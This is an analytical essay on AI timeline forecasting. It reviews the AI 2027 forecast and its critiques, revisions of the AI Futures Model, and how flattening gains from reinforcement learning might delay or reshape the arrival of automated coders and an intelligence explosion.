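Most of the change came from correcting how AI speeds up research, which added 13 months to the first method's forecast and eight to the second's. In the original simulation, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast for as long as they stayed that productive. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Lifland told AXRP that an AI that made research a million times faster would still achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limits.

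Lifland also changed the chance of the superexponential case in the first method from a fixed 45% from the start to 25% at the start, rising as the horizon lengthens. This added five months. None of the listed changes altered the 4.5-month doubling time, so the revised forecast still relied on the fast pace of 2024 and early 2025.

### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. Another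 reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also objected that the original forecast included no uncertainty about the 10% figure. The result is sensitive to it. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, the date for Jurkovic's requirement moves from August 2027 to March 2028.

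METR's data were not enough to determine the shape of the curve either. titotal found two faster-than-exponential curves that matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal argued that the recent speedup might be a temporary bump or a shift to a faster but steady exponential trend.

The AI Futures Project replied in detail in late 2025. It agreed that a lower starting horizon should give a later date, but argued that the first doubling time should then be longer too. The difficulty of a doubling depends on what the AI can already do, so a curve that starts at 7.5 minutes should begin with a doubling time of five months and reach 4.5 months at 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it does not help to choose between curves that start from the same point.

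The group defended superexponential growth and wrote that it should have given it a weight above 45%. It argued mainly on conceptual grounds that the horizon eventually becomes infinite and that general skills such as planning and error correction help with all long tasks. The group agreed with titotal that the recent speedup was not strong evidence. That concession removes much of the support that agency training gave to the original weight.

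The conceptual argument implies that later doublings need less progress, but how long they take still depends on how fast AI is progressing. If planning and error correction improve mainly through RL on long tasks, slower RL growth would delay the doublings even on a superexponential curve.

titotal also extended the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research in 2022. The group traced this to a coding error, and fixing it made the first method's median nine months later. Together with the May changes and other corrections, this moved Lifland's median to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. titotal also pointed out that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend did not come from the model. The group later found that an error in the graph had made the curve rise too steeply in 2025.

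Lifland has acknowledged that he relied heavily on judgement for these numbers. He told AXRP that he had split the original weights almost evenly because he expected superexponential growth but saw little empirical support for it and knew that many others disagreed. The 10% figure simply seemed reasonable to him. When the interviewer asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland replied that forecasts would unavoidably depend on intuition in this way until forecasters agreed on a better trend.

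### Grading the scenario

The scenario contains enough specific predictions to compare its pace with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the scenario's one-year period from full coding automation to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After accounting for slower growth in compute and research staff, the group moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

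The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Compute growth was mostly on pace, although the group's best guess was that nobody had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

Whether time horizons were growing as fast as AI 2027 forecast depends on the comparison. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was well behind the forecast, largely because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its figure for the starting point. The project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about what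 it had originally thought was true of early 2025, even though AI's contribution had grown considerably over the year.

The group averaged predictions within each category first, because seven of the 15 were about compute. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise may reflect changes in the grading. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the late-2025 compute predictions, and began grading public and internal research speedups separately.

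These scores are useful evidence about the speed of AI progress. A sharp slowdown in early 2026 should have lowered the score, but the score did not drop, which fits the continued fast pace in other capability measures. The scores are much weaker evidence about gains from RL, because revenue can grow when more people use the same models, and better pretraining could hide a flattening of RL gains in the scores, as it could in the capability trends.

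Converting a score into a date also requires assuming that real progress will continue at the same pace relative to the scenario. Most of the progress graded in February came from 2025, when RL compute may still have been catching up at several companies. If so, the 65% figure reflects a period of fast gains, and the later pace could be lower.

The time-horizon score is also hard to interpret because the curves had barely separated by early 2026. Over the 11 months from March 2025, the superexponential curve that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months averages one doubling every 126 days, compared with 137 days if the doubling time stays constant. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) used a doubling time of 125 days for the 80% horizon, based on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and extrapolated to a one-month horizon in February 2029. The data are far too noisy for an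 11-day difference to show which curve is right.

The scenario requires much faster gains after 2025. The simulation run that closely matched actual progress in 2025 reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three work-weeks, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour early that year, so matching the run through the end of the year would take about seven more doublings in ten months. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would grow less than fivefold in that time.

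## How the AI Futures Model responds to slower gains

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It still relies on METR's time-horizon trend, but it also represents the compute and labour that go into AI research, so its forecasts move later if either grows more slowly. The model doesn't represent RL separately, so a forecaster who expects gains from RL to flatten has to change another setting. Depending on which one they change, the Automated Coder (AC) arrives a few months or more than ten years later.

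### From research inputs to the Automated Coder

The model simulates the leading AI company, which splits its compute in fixed proportions between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. Human engineers and AI coders supply coding labour. Coding labour and experiment compute produce research, which makes software more efficient. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which adds coding labour and speeds up further research.

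METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight. Its equation for software progress is:

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

Software efficiency, S, grows at the rate S′/S = R/S^β, where S′ is how fast S increases, R is research output, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As S rises, a company needs more and more research to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

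If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, and AI permanently doubles research output, software progress doubles at first, then falls back as the easier ideas run out. In the long run, software is 2^(1/0.65), or 2.9, times as efficient as it would have been without the doubling. At Kwa's starting pace of 5x a year, that equals about eight months of progress. The original AI 2027 forecast left this slowdown out.

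Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model uses time horizon only to set the effective compute that AC requires. The forecaster chooses the present doubling time of the horizon, the horizon an AC would need, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Together with the present growth of effective compute, these choices determine how much more effective compute is needed to reach AC.

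As an illustration, let effective compute grow by 1.1 OOMs a year, which is also the starting pace in Kwa's version. If the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes 0.37 OOMs. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings:

| Present doubling time | Every doubling equally hard | Each doubling 10% easier than the last |
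|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 OOMs, 3.7 years | 2.5 OOMs, 2.3 years |
| 5.5 months | 5.5 OOMs, 5.0 years | 3.5 OOMs, 3.1 years |
| 7 months | 7.0 OOMs, 6.4 years | 4.4 OOMs, 4.0 years |

The years are based on effective compute growing at a constant pace. In the full model, the pace changes because AI speeds up research while growth in compute and staff slows.

### Ways to enter a flattening

In this model, a longer doubling time raises the effective compute that AC requires, but does not slow AI progress. A flattening of RL would slow progress towards the requirement without changing it. A longer doubling time is therefore an odd way to represent that flattening, but it can produce the right date.

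In the earlier illustration with two kinds of compute, which used Ord's exchange rate, total progress fell from 2.1 to 1.3 OOMs a year after parity. A horizon that doubles every four months at the faster pace would double every six and a half months at the slower one. Someone who accepts that illustration can enter 6.5 months in the model instead of 4. This adds 27 months over 11 equally hard doublings, or 17 months if each doubling is 10% easier than the last. The full correction is appropriate only if the four-month pace comes entirely from the catch-up period. For anyone who thinks the leading companies were close to parity by early 2026, a value between 4 and 6.5 months fits better.

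The model's developers made part of this correction at the start. Kokotajlo and Lifland both used a median doubling time of 5.5 months in December 2025, although the recent trend was closer to four months. One reader objected that the acceleration might be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. One of the developers replied that uncertainty about the current doubling time already covered this possibility.

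A forecaster could also raise the horizon that AC requires. This makes sense if RL works well on METR's checkable tasks but carries over poorly to a company's real projects, because a given measured horizon would then indicate less ability on those projects. Raising the requirement from one working year to three adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Slowing the growth of total compute is a poorer way to represent slower RL gains, because a company can keep buying chips after reaching parity.

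Slower software progress seems to be the model's closest match to slower gains from RL, since the model counts those gains as software. But slowing software progress has a surprisingly small effect in Kwa's version of the model. A rough run with every parameter at the middle of its range reaches 99% automation of AI research in early 2033, near METR's published median of 2032. Cutting the starting rate of software progress from 5x to 3x a year delays this by four or five months. Halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale throughout, so that it starts at 1.6x a year instead of 2.6x, moves the date to about 2040.

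The difference comes from β. When software improves more slowly, more of the easy ideas remain for later, so progress recovers towards the pace that growing compute and labour can support. That recovery is hard to justify if progress slowed because companies had already used up the easy gains from RL. A forecaster who believes this should also raise β. Kwa found that setting β to 0.9 moves the date to 2034, and that the date depends most on β and on how quickly better AI automates more tasks. Kwa's list of parameters gives no range for the 5x rate, although estimates of software progress from 2024 and 2025 may include much of the RL catch-up.

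The model cannot represent some causes of flattening gains, such as a shortage of good RL tasks, because it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland adjusts for this by judgement. In December he added about a year and a half to the model's median for AC, mainly to allow for data bottlenecks and for mistakes nobody had found yet.

### What the published runs show

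Kokotajlo reported that the AI Futures Project's December model, with his parameters, had a median for AC in 2029. When he replaced superexponential growth of the horizon with exponential growth and kept everything else fixed, AC came about five years later, in 2034. When he also used the four-month doubling time of the RL period, AC came in 2030.

Shortening the doubling time by a month and a half moved AC by about four years, more than the faster doublings alone would explain. At the time, Kokotajlo's median requirement for AC was an 80% horizon of three years. Reaching that from about half an hour takes between 13 and 14 doublings, so saving 1.5 months on each gives only 20 months. The rest of the shift probably comes from the model's projection that compute and staff will grow more slowly in later years. If AC does not arrive before that slowdown, each remaining order of magnitude takes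 longer, so a flattening of RL gains would delay AC by more than its direct effect on the pace of progress implies.

Other users found larger effects from the setting that makes later doublings easier. Kwa wrote that it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. One user of the public tool made all doublings equally hard and got AC in 2042, eight years later than Kokotajlo's exponential case. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the setting's value, and built his own version without it.

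These sensitivities show how fragile the time-horizon method is, but not all of them are estimates of what flattening RL would do. Choosing exponential growth means rejecting the idea that general skills such as planning make longer tasks progressively easier, and slower growth in RL compute gives little reason to reject it. Kokotajlo also doubted that his other parameters should stay fixed in the exponential case. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon, so someone who insists on exponential growth needs another interpretation of the horizon, and perhaps another requirement for AC.

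The doubling-time comparison is more relevant to RL. It suggests that if the horizon returns to its long-run trend and growth is not superexponential, AC is likely to arrive in the mid-2030s or later. If growth is superexponential, the delay is more likely to be one to two years.

### Why the first version gave later dates

The AI Futures Model's first forecast for the superhuman coder was three to five years later than the AI 2027 forecast. Most of the change had causes other than an expected end to the RL boom.

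With Lifland's median parameters, the time-horizon method from AI 2027 gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year gap from the superexponential date as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
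| New parameter estimates, mostly for time-horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year change comes from diminishing returns to research and from lower estimates of how much AI helps in the years before the superhuman coder. A bug in the old code accounted for about half of the reduction in those estimates.

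Only the new parameter estimates depend much on recent capability gains. About 0.6 years of that change came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old median parameters had predicted, even though RL was expanding rapidly in 2025. The group wrote that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo, who used different parameters, said his own shift was more like two years, from 2027 to 2029.

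The corrections also made the forecast more sensitive to a slowdown in gains from training. In the old model, AI assistance sped up research so much before the superhuman coder arrived that it could have made up for weaker gains. In the new model, AI assistance speeds up research less in the early years, so slower underlying progress has a larger effect on the forecast date.

### The April 2026 revision

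Three months later, the forecasts moved partway back. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo shifted his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland shifted his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

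The group based the shorter doubling times on METR's revised tasks, new models that continued the fast trend since 2024, and further analysis of the existing data. This was reasonable, since the slowdown Kokotajlo had thought likely in December had not appeared. But all of the new data came from the period of RL expansion, and the April setting left much less room than the December setting for growth to fall back to its earlier pace.

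Cutting the doubling time by 1 to 1.5 months was one of the main changes that moved the forecast about a year and a half earlier. A flattening that raised Kokotajlo's figure from 4 months to 6.5 would be a larger change in the opposite direction, and would probably return his median to 2029 or later, even with the lower horizon requirement.

### Three anchors and one pace of progress

By August 2026 the group had become less comfortable relying on time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other ways, which it calls anchors, to set the capability an AC requires.

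One new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecaster enters the present uplift and how quickly uplift minus one doubles, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI could replace all the human engineers. The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecaster guesses what revenue would accompany AC and extends the curve to that revenue. Each forecaster then takes a weighted mixture of the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight.

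All three gave similar dates for AC, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, so he was struck that the methods had agreed "independently" and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of a simpler uplift model before setting his.

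The dates from all three anchors depend on whether fast gains last. Each anchor sets the capability level that AC requires, but the model uses the same projections of compute, labour and software to calculate when AI reaches that level. If those projections are too fast, all three dates are too early.

A change of units makes this clear. The model's ECI score was growing by 15 points a year in August. The two-input illustration gave about 9 points a year after parity. If each anchor's relationship to ECI stays the same, the slowdown has these effects:

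| Anchor | Step | ECI points | Time at 15 points a year | Time at 9 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | One doubling | 5 | 4 months | 6.7 months |
| Coding uplift | One doubling of uplift minus one | 6.25 | 5 months | 8.3 months |
| Revenue | Tenfold growth | 15 | 12 months | 20 months |

Every step takes two-thirds longer, so the three anchors would still give matching dates, but later ones. With Kokotajlo's median parameters, the simplest uplift calculation puts AC about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. At the slower pace, AC takes 35 months and arrives in July 2029.

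The agreement does protect against errors that affect only one measure. Cotra noted that human completion times for METR's longest tasks were more often guessed than measured. Surveys of employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Revenue depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to customers. These problems are unlikely to all shift the date in the same direction by the same amount, so a flaw in METR's tasks is now a less convincing reason to reject the forecast.

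A better test would fit each anchor to data from before the RL expansion and check whether it predicted the data since then. This is hardly possible for uplift. Kwa expected any such test of a research-automation model to fail for lack of data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The August version had other weaknesses. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, noted that its projections of compute and labour dated from the previous December. They also made little allowance for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

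### When faster progress surprised the model

The next surprise was an apparent speedup rather than a flattening. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

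The group kept the model's parameter ranges but selected only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7x figure. In these runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers, not only its coders, was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimated speedup of 1.2x in May 2026 gave a later date, because it ruled out some of the fastest-growing runs. After also considering other methods, all the forecasters expected this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

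The result depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. If AI accounted for only 20%, its contribution would be 1.15x, which would have been little surprise under the model.

RL offers one alternative cause. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore have come from adopting large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI, without AI having sped up the research.

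This is a serious objection to selecting runs by the 1.7x figure. If it is right, the model wrongly represents a gain from RL as a feedback loop that will keep getting stronger. It doesn't follow that progress is about to slow, since nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's faster trend as roughly straight after the break. The timing also fits other explanations. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in experiment compute a likely driver. Experiment compute is already an input to the AI Futures Model, so faster growth in it could explain some of the surprise without any extra automation.

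Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That estimate seems more reasonable than the dates from the selected runs, because those runs came from the far tail of the August forecast and a modest error in the estimate used to select them would change which runs remain.

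With the November dates, a flattening also has less time to delay AC. A 38% fall in the pace of progress adds 13 months if AC is 21 months away, but less than two if it is three months away.

### The six-week training delay

Anthropic's decision at the end of November to delay pretraining its next model provided an unusual test of how the AI Futures Model treats training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

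In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the model's median estimate of the pause's effect was a delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, about 6% of the pause's length. He thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The estimate is so low mainly because research continues during the pause. In most of the model's simulations, more than half of the progress towards advanced AI comes from software. When pretraining starts again, the company can use the improvements its researchers found in the meantime. Since August the model has simulated the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm improves the company's AI only once the company has trained a system with it.

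Delaying the use of new models for research has a much larger effect. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout takeoff, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These waits interrupt the feedback from better AI to faster research, and the model's forecasts depend much more on that feedback than on when a single training run begins.

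A flattening of RL could set the forecast back by more than a few days, because it would reduce the gains from every training run for years, whereas a postponed run can still deliver all of its expected gains. The estimate of two to three days may itself be too low. One reason is that the AI Futures Model uses a single measure of training compute. If more pretraining makes RL more productive, as Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments, delaying the next base model also delays the best use of RL compute, and the model cannot represent that loss.

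## Whether flattening would slow a takeoff

Weaker gains from RL could delay the start of a takeoff, because a company whose models improve more slowly automates its research later. They could also change how fast AI improves after that, but a delay can happen without a slowdown. If the Automated Coder (AC) arrives in 2030 instead of 2028 and superintelligence follows 18 months later either way, flattening has delayed the takeoff by two years without slowing it. The delay is a safer prediction than a slowdown. The effect on speed depends on how much RL still matters once AI does most of the research, and flattening could even speed up the takeoff.

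### When each improvement speeds up the next

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, weigh two opposing effects. Better software gets more research labour out of the same chips, which speeds up the next improvement, but each improvement takes more research than the last. To measure which effect is larger, they use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

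Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the company now does research twice as fast. The ratio between the two doubling times, which the AI Futures Project calls b, is therefore:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the explosion fizzles out unless the company adds compute. With a first doubling of six months, the formula gives these times:

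| r | b | First five doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 15 months | 3 days |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 17 months | 10 days |
| 1.56 | 0.78 | 19 months | 19 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months | 29 months |

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill calculated from historical data on three subfields of AI research.

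Flattening could affect this calculation in two ways. If models improve more slowly, so that the first doubling takes nine months instead of six, every time in the table increases by half, but progress still accelerates in the same cases as before. Flattening could also lower r. A fall from 1.2 to 0.8 adds 20 months to the first five doublings and makes progress slow down instead of accelerating, so that by the tenth doubling it has nearly stalled.

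The historical estimates are too weak to rule out a fall of that size. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors that work in opposite directions. Some analyses underestimated past software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. They also ignored that some innovations help much more at large scale, so fast software progress might be hard without larger training runs. If the data count growth in RL compute as better algorithms, the estimate of r is too high, because researchers seem to have achieved more per unit of effort than they did.

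### Research taste after the Automated Coder

Davidson and Houlden convert all improvements into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this less natural than measuring research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Its own model tracks taste separately from coding. Kwa's simpler model for METR does not, so Kwa presents it as a model of timelines, not takeoff. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE continue past the automation of research, but the AI Futures Project notes that their developers never claimed they were built to do this well.

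The first stage after AC ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, AI already has good taste when AC arrives, and that taste improves quickly afterward. In the next stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, reaching top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and then superintelligence. In the model, a superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

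Extra coding labour matters less and less during these stages because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends on how much it learns from each experiment. The group therefore asks whether better research taste alone, with no extra coding or compute, would make each doubling of AI's research speedup take less time than the one before. It calls this a taste-only singularity.

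The condition resembles the one for r. Each doubling of effective compute improves taste by some amount, and each doubling of software efficiency makes the next improvement harder to find by some amount. In the median case in December 2025, taste improved by 0.248 doublings, but further progress became 0.315 doublings harder. This gives:

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would therefore take 20% longer than the one before. This estimate is very uncertain, since doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast, where b was about 0.7.

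A takeoff can still happen with a value above 1, because the full model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, though he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about individual parameters.

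### How weak returns could carry over into the takeoff

Flattening could slow a takeoff most directly through its effect on taste. If RL taught models less about research for each unit of effective compute, the figure of 0.248 would fall. A 20% fall would raise b from 1.2 to 1.5, so each doubling would take 50% longer than the last. A 27% rise would lower b to 1. Fairly small changes in how well taste improves can therefore determine whether progress accelerates.

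The group based its figure on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. There is no such record for taste, which may improve more slowly than skills that software can check. The newest evidence, however, points to faster improvement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that, because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland had raised his median for the pace of taste improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7x to 4x. With everything else at the December median, those two changes would lower b to about 1.07. According to Halstead, the preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans. But the tasks were verifiable, and RL should work best on such tasks, so the results are limited evidence about the judgement calls in frontier research.

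The effect also depends on which gains flatten. If RL still improves coding but carries over poorly to research taste, AIs reach AC with relatively poor taste, and the next stage is slow. If coding gains flatten instead, AC arrives later, but taste has had longer to catch up. The time from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher could then be shorter even though both arrive later, and a forecaster who measures takeoff from AC would then record a faster takeoff despite slower AI progress.

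Weak returns could also increase the compute needed for the experiments that lead to each advance. If a new training method improves results by half as much, researchers need about four times as many trials to distinguish the improvement from random variation with the same confidence. Some RL results also appear only in long runs, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Whether more AI researchers could make up for this depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate this elasticity of substitution in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If it is high, more researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips, for instance by planning experiments more carefully. If it is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and compute, so extra researchers would have nothing to do without extra chips.

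In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so limited compute need not stop an acceleration. In an alternative version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, the elasticity of substitution was close to zero. The data were limited, particularly on research compute and wages, and nobody has settled which version is more accurate. RL results give some reason to take the second seriously. Larger models reached much higher ceilings in tests by Khatri and colleagues, and RL worked better after more pretraining in tests by Shen and colleagues. A method that looks useless on a small model might therefore work well at the frontier, and a company would learn this only by running the larger test.

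Training time could also slow a takeoff. Since August, the AI Futures Model has included the training run needed to put better algorithms to use, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This matters for doublings as short as the ten-day and three-day ones in the table. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, eight doublings take about 19 months. If training means that no doubling can take less than two months, they take about 23 months, and nearly all of the added time comes from the later doublings.

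RL could make that minimum longer. On a fixed fleet of chips, an RL stage that needs ten times as much compute for the same gain takes ten times as long. Long tasks also cause a delay that more chips can't fully remove, since the model must finish some attempts before it can learn from them. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus for about 90 RL steps. If each step had waited for attempts lasting eight hours, the training would have taken 30 days. Companies can shorten this by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, or by training on shorter pieces of a task, so 30 days is not a minimum.

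Halstead allowed for such delays in his own forecast. He gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would make the time from AC to TED-AI at least six months. The group had overlooked one such step, retraining, until recently, and acknowledged that there might be others.

### What it costs to run the researchers

RL and inference compute can partly replace each other, so a company with disappointing gains from RL might still build an automated researcher by letting the model think much longer. Ord estimates that 100 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 10,000 times more RL compute. The company would spend far less on training, but it would pay for the extra inference every time it used the automated researcher.

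Suppose a company's chips can run 200,000 automated researchers, the number of coders in AI 2027. If each researcher needs 100 times as many tokens to do the same work, the same chips can run only 2,000. Each may also take far longer to finish a task, unless it can do parts of its thinking in parallel.

Research output would fall by less than the number of copies, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. In the AI Futures Model, the speedup from extra coders is roughly the square root of their number, so a hundredth as many copies would do about a tenth as much useful work. The loss would be smaller still if experiment compute were already the main limit on research.

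Heavy inference use could also delay the takeoff's official start, because an AC must replace the company's human coders using no more than 5% of the company's compute. If an AI that used exactly 5% came to need 100 times as many tokens, it would require five times the company's total compute. It might be able to do all the coding but still not count as an AC because the company had too few chips to run it.

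Longer thinking could be worth the extra compute if it lets AI do work that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which produce more AI research from each unit of compute, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so progress on one can't fully replace progress on another.

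The second kind matters because the work left to people limits how much research can speed up. If people must still do 10% of the work at their usual pace, research can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the other 90% instantly. If a more expensive AI cuts the human share to 2%, the limit rises to 50 times. A company might therefore do better with 2,000 slow, capable AI copies than with 200,000 cheap ones that keep waiting for people. It would probably use both and give the routine work to the cheap copies.

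The cost disadvantage would also be temporary. Removing it would take a hundredfold saving, or between six and seven doublings of efficiency, and automated researchers would work partly on finding such savings. If the cost of a given capability fell tenfold a year, each researcher would cost as little after two years as one of the original 200,000. Flattening would then have slowed the beginning of the takeoff much more than the end. This depends on the first few thousand researchers being productive enough to find the savings.

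### Better methods and a larger stock of chips

Automated researchers would not be limited to RL as companies practise it today. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible, trouble learning continually on the job and trouble learning from few examples. He thought scaled-up versions of current systems might automate most AI research without overcoming either one, and that fundamental changes in method would follow soon after research accelerated. If he is right, a flattening of gains from RL would delay the first automated researchers, but they could then make RL's limits much less important.

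The argument is strongest if RL takes AI most of the way to automating AI research before its gains run out. If the gains run out earlier, human researchers have to find a replacement for RL at their normal speed. Testing a new method may also require large experiments, in which case compute remains a bottleneck.

If automation came later, the company would also have more chips. If its compute grew 2.6x a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model, a two-year delay would give it almost seven times as many, and a three-year delay almost 18 times. The extra chips would make up for part of the hundredfold loss in copies from the inference example and allow more experiments. Kokotajlo suspected that this could make takeoff extremely fast on longer timelines. He added that the first methods to succeed would probably waste a lot of compute, leaving large savings for automated researchers to find.

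The AI Futures Model shows the opposite relationship. In 35% of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, b is below the AI 2027 value, compared with 17% of all simulations. The parameters that make AI assistance more powerful bring the coder sooner and also speed up later progress. The group also assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste.

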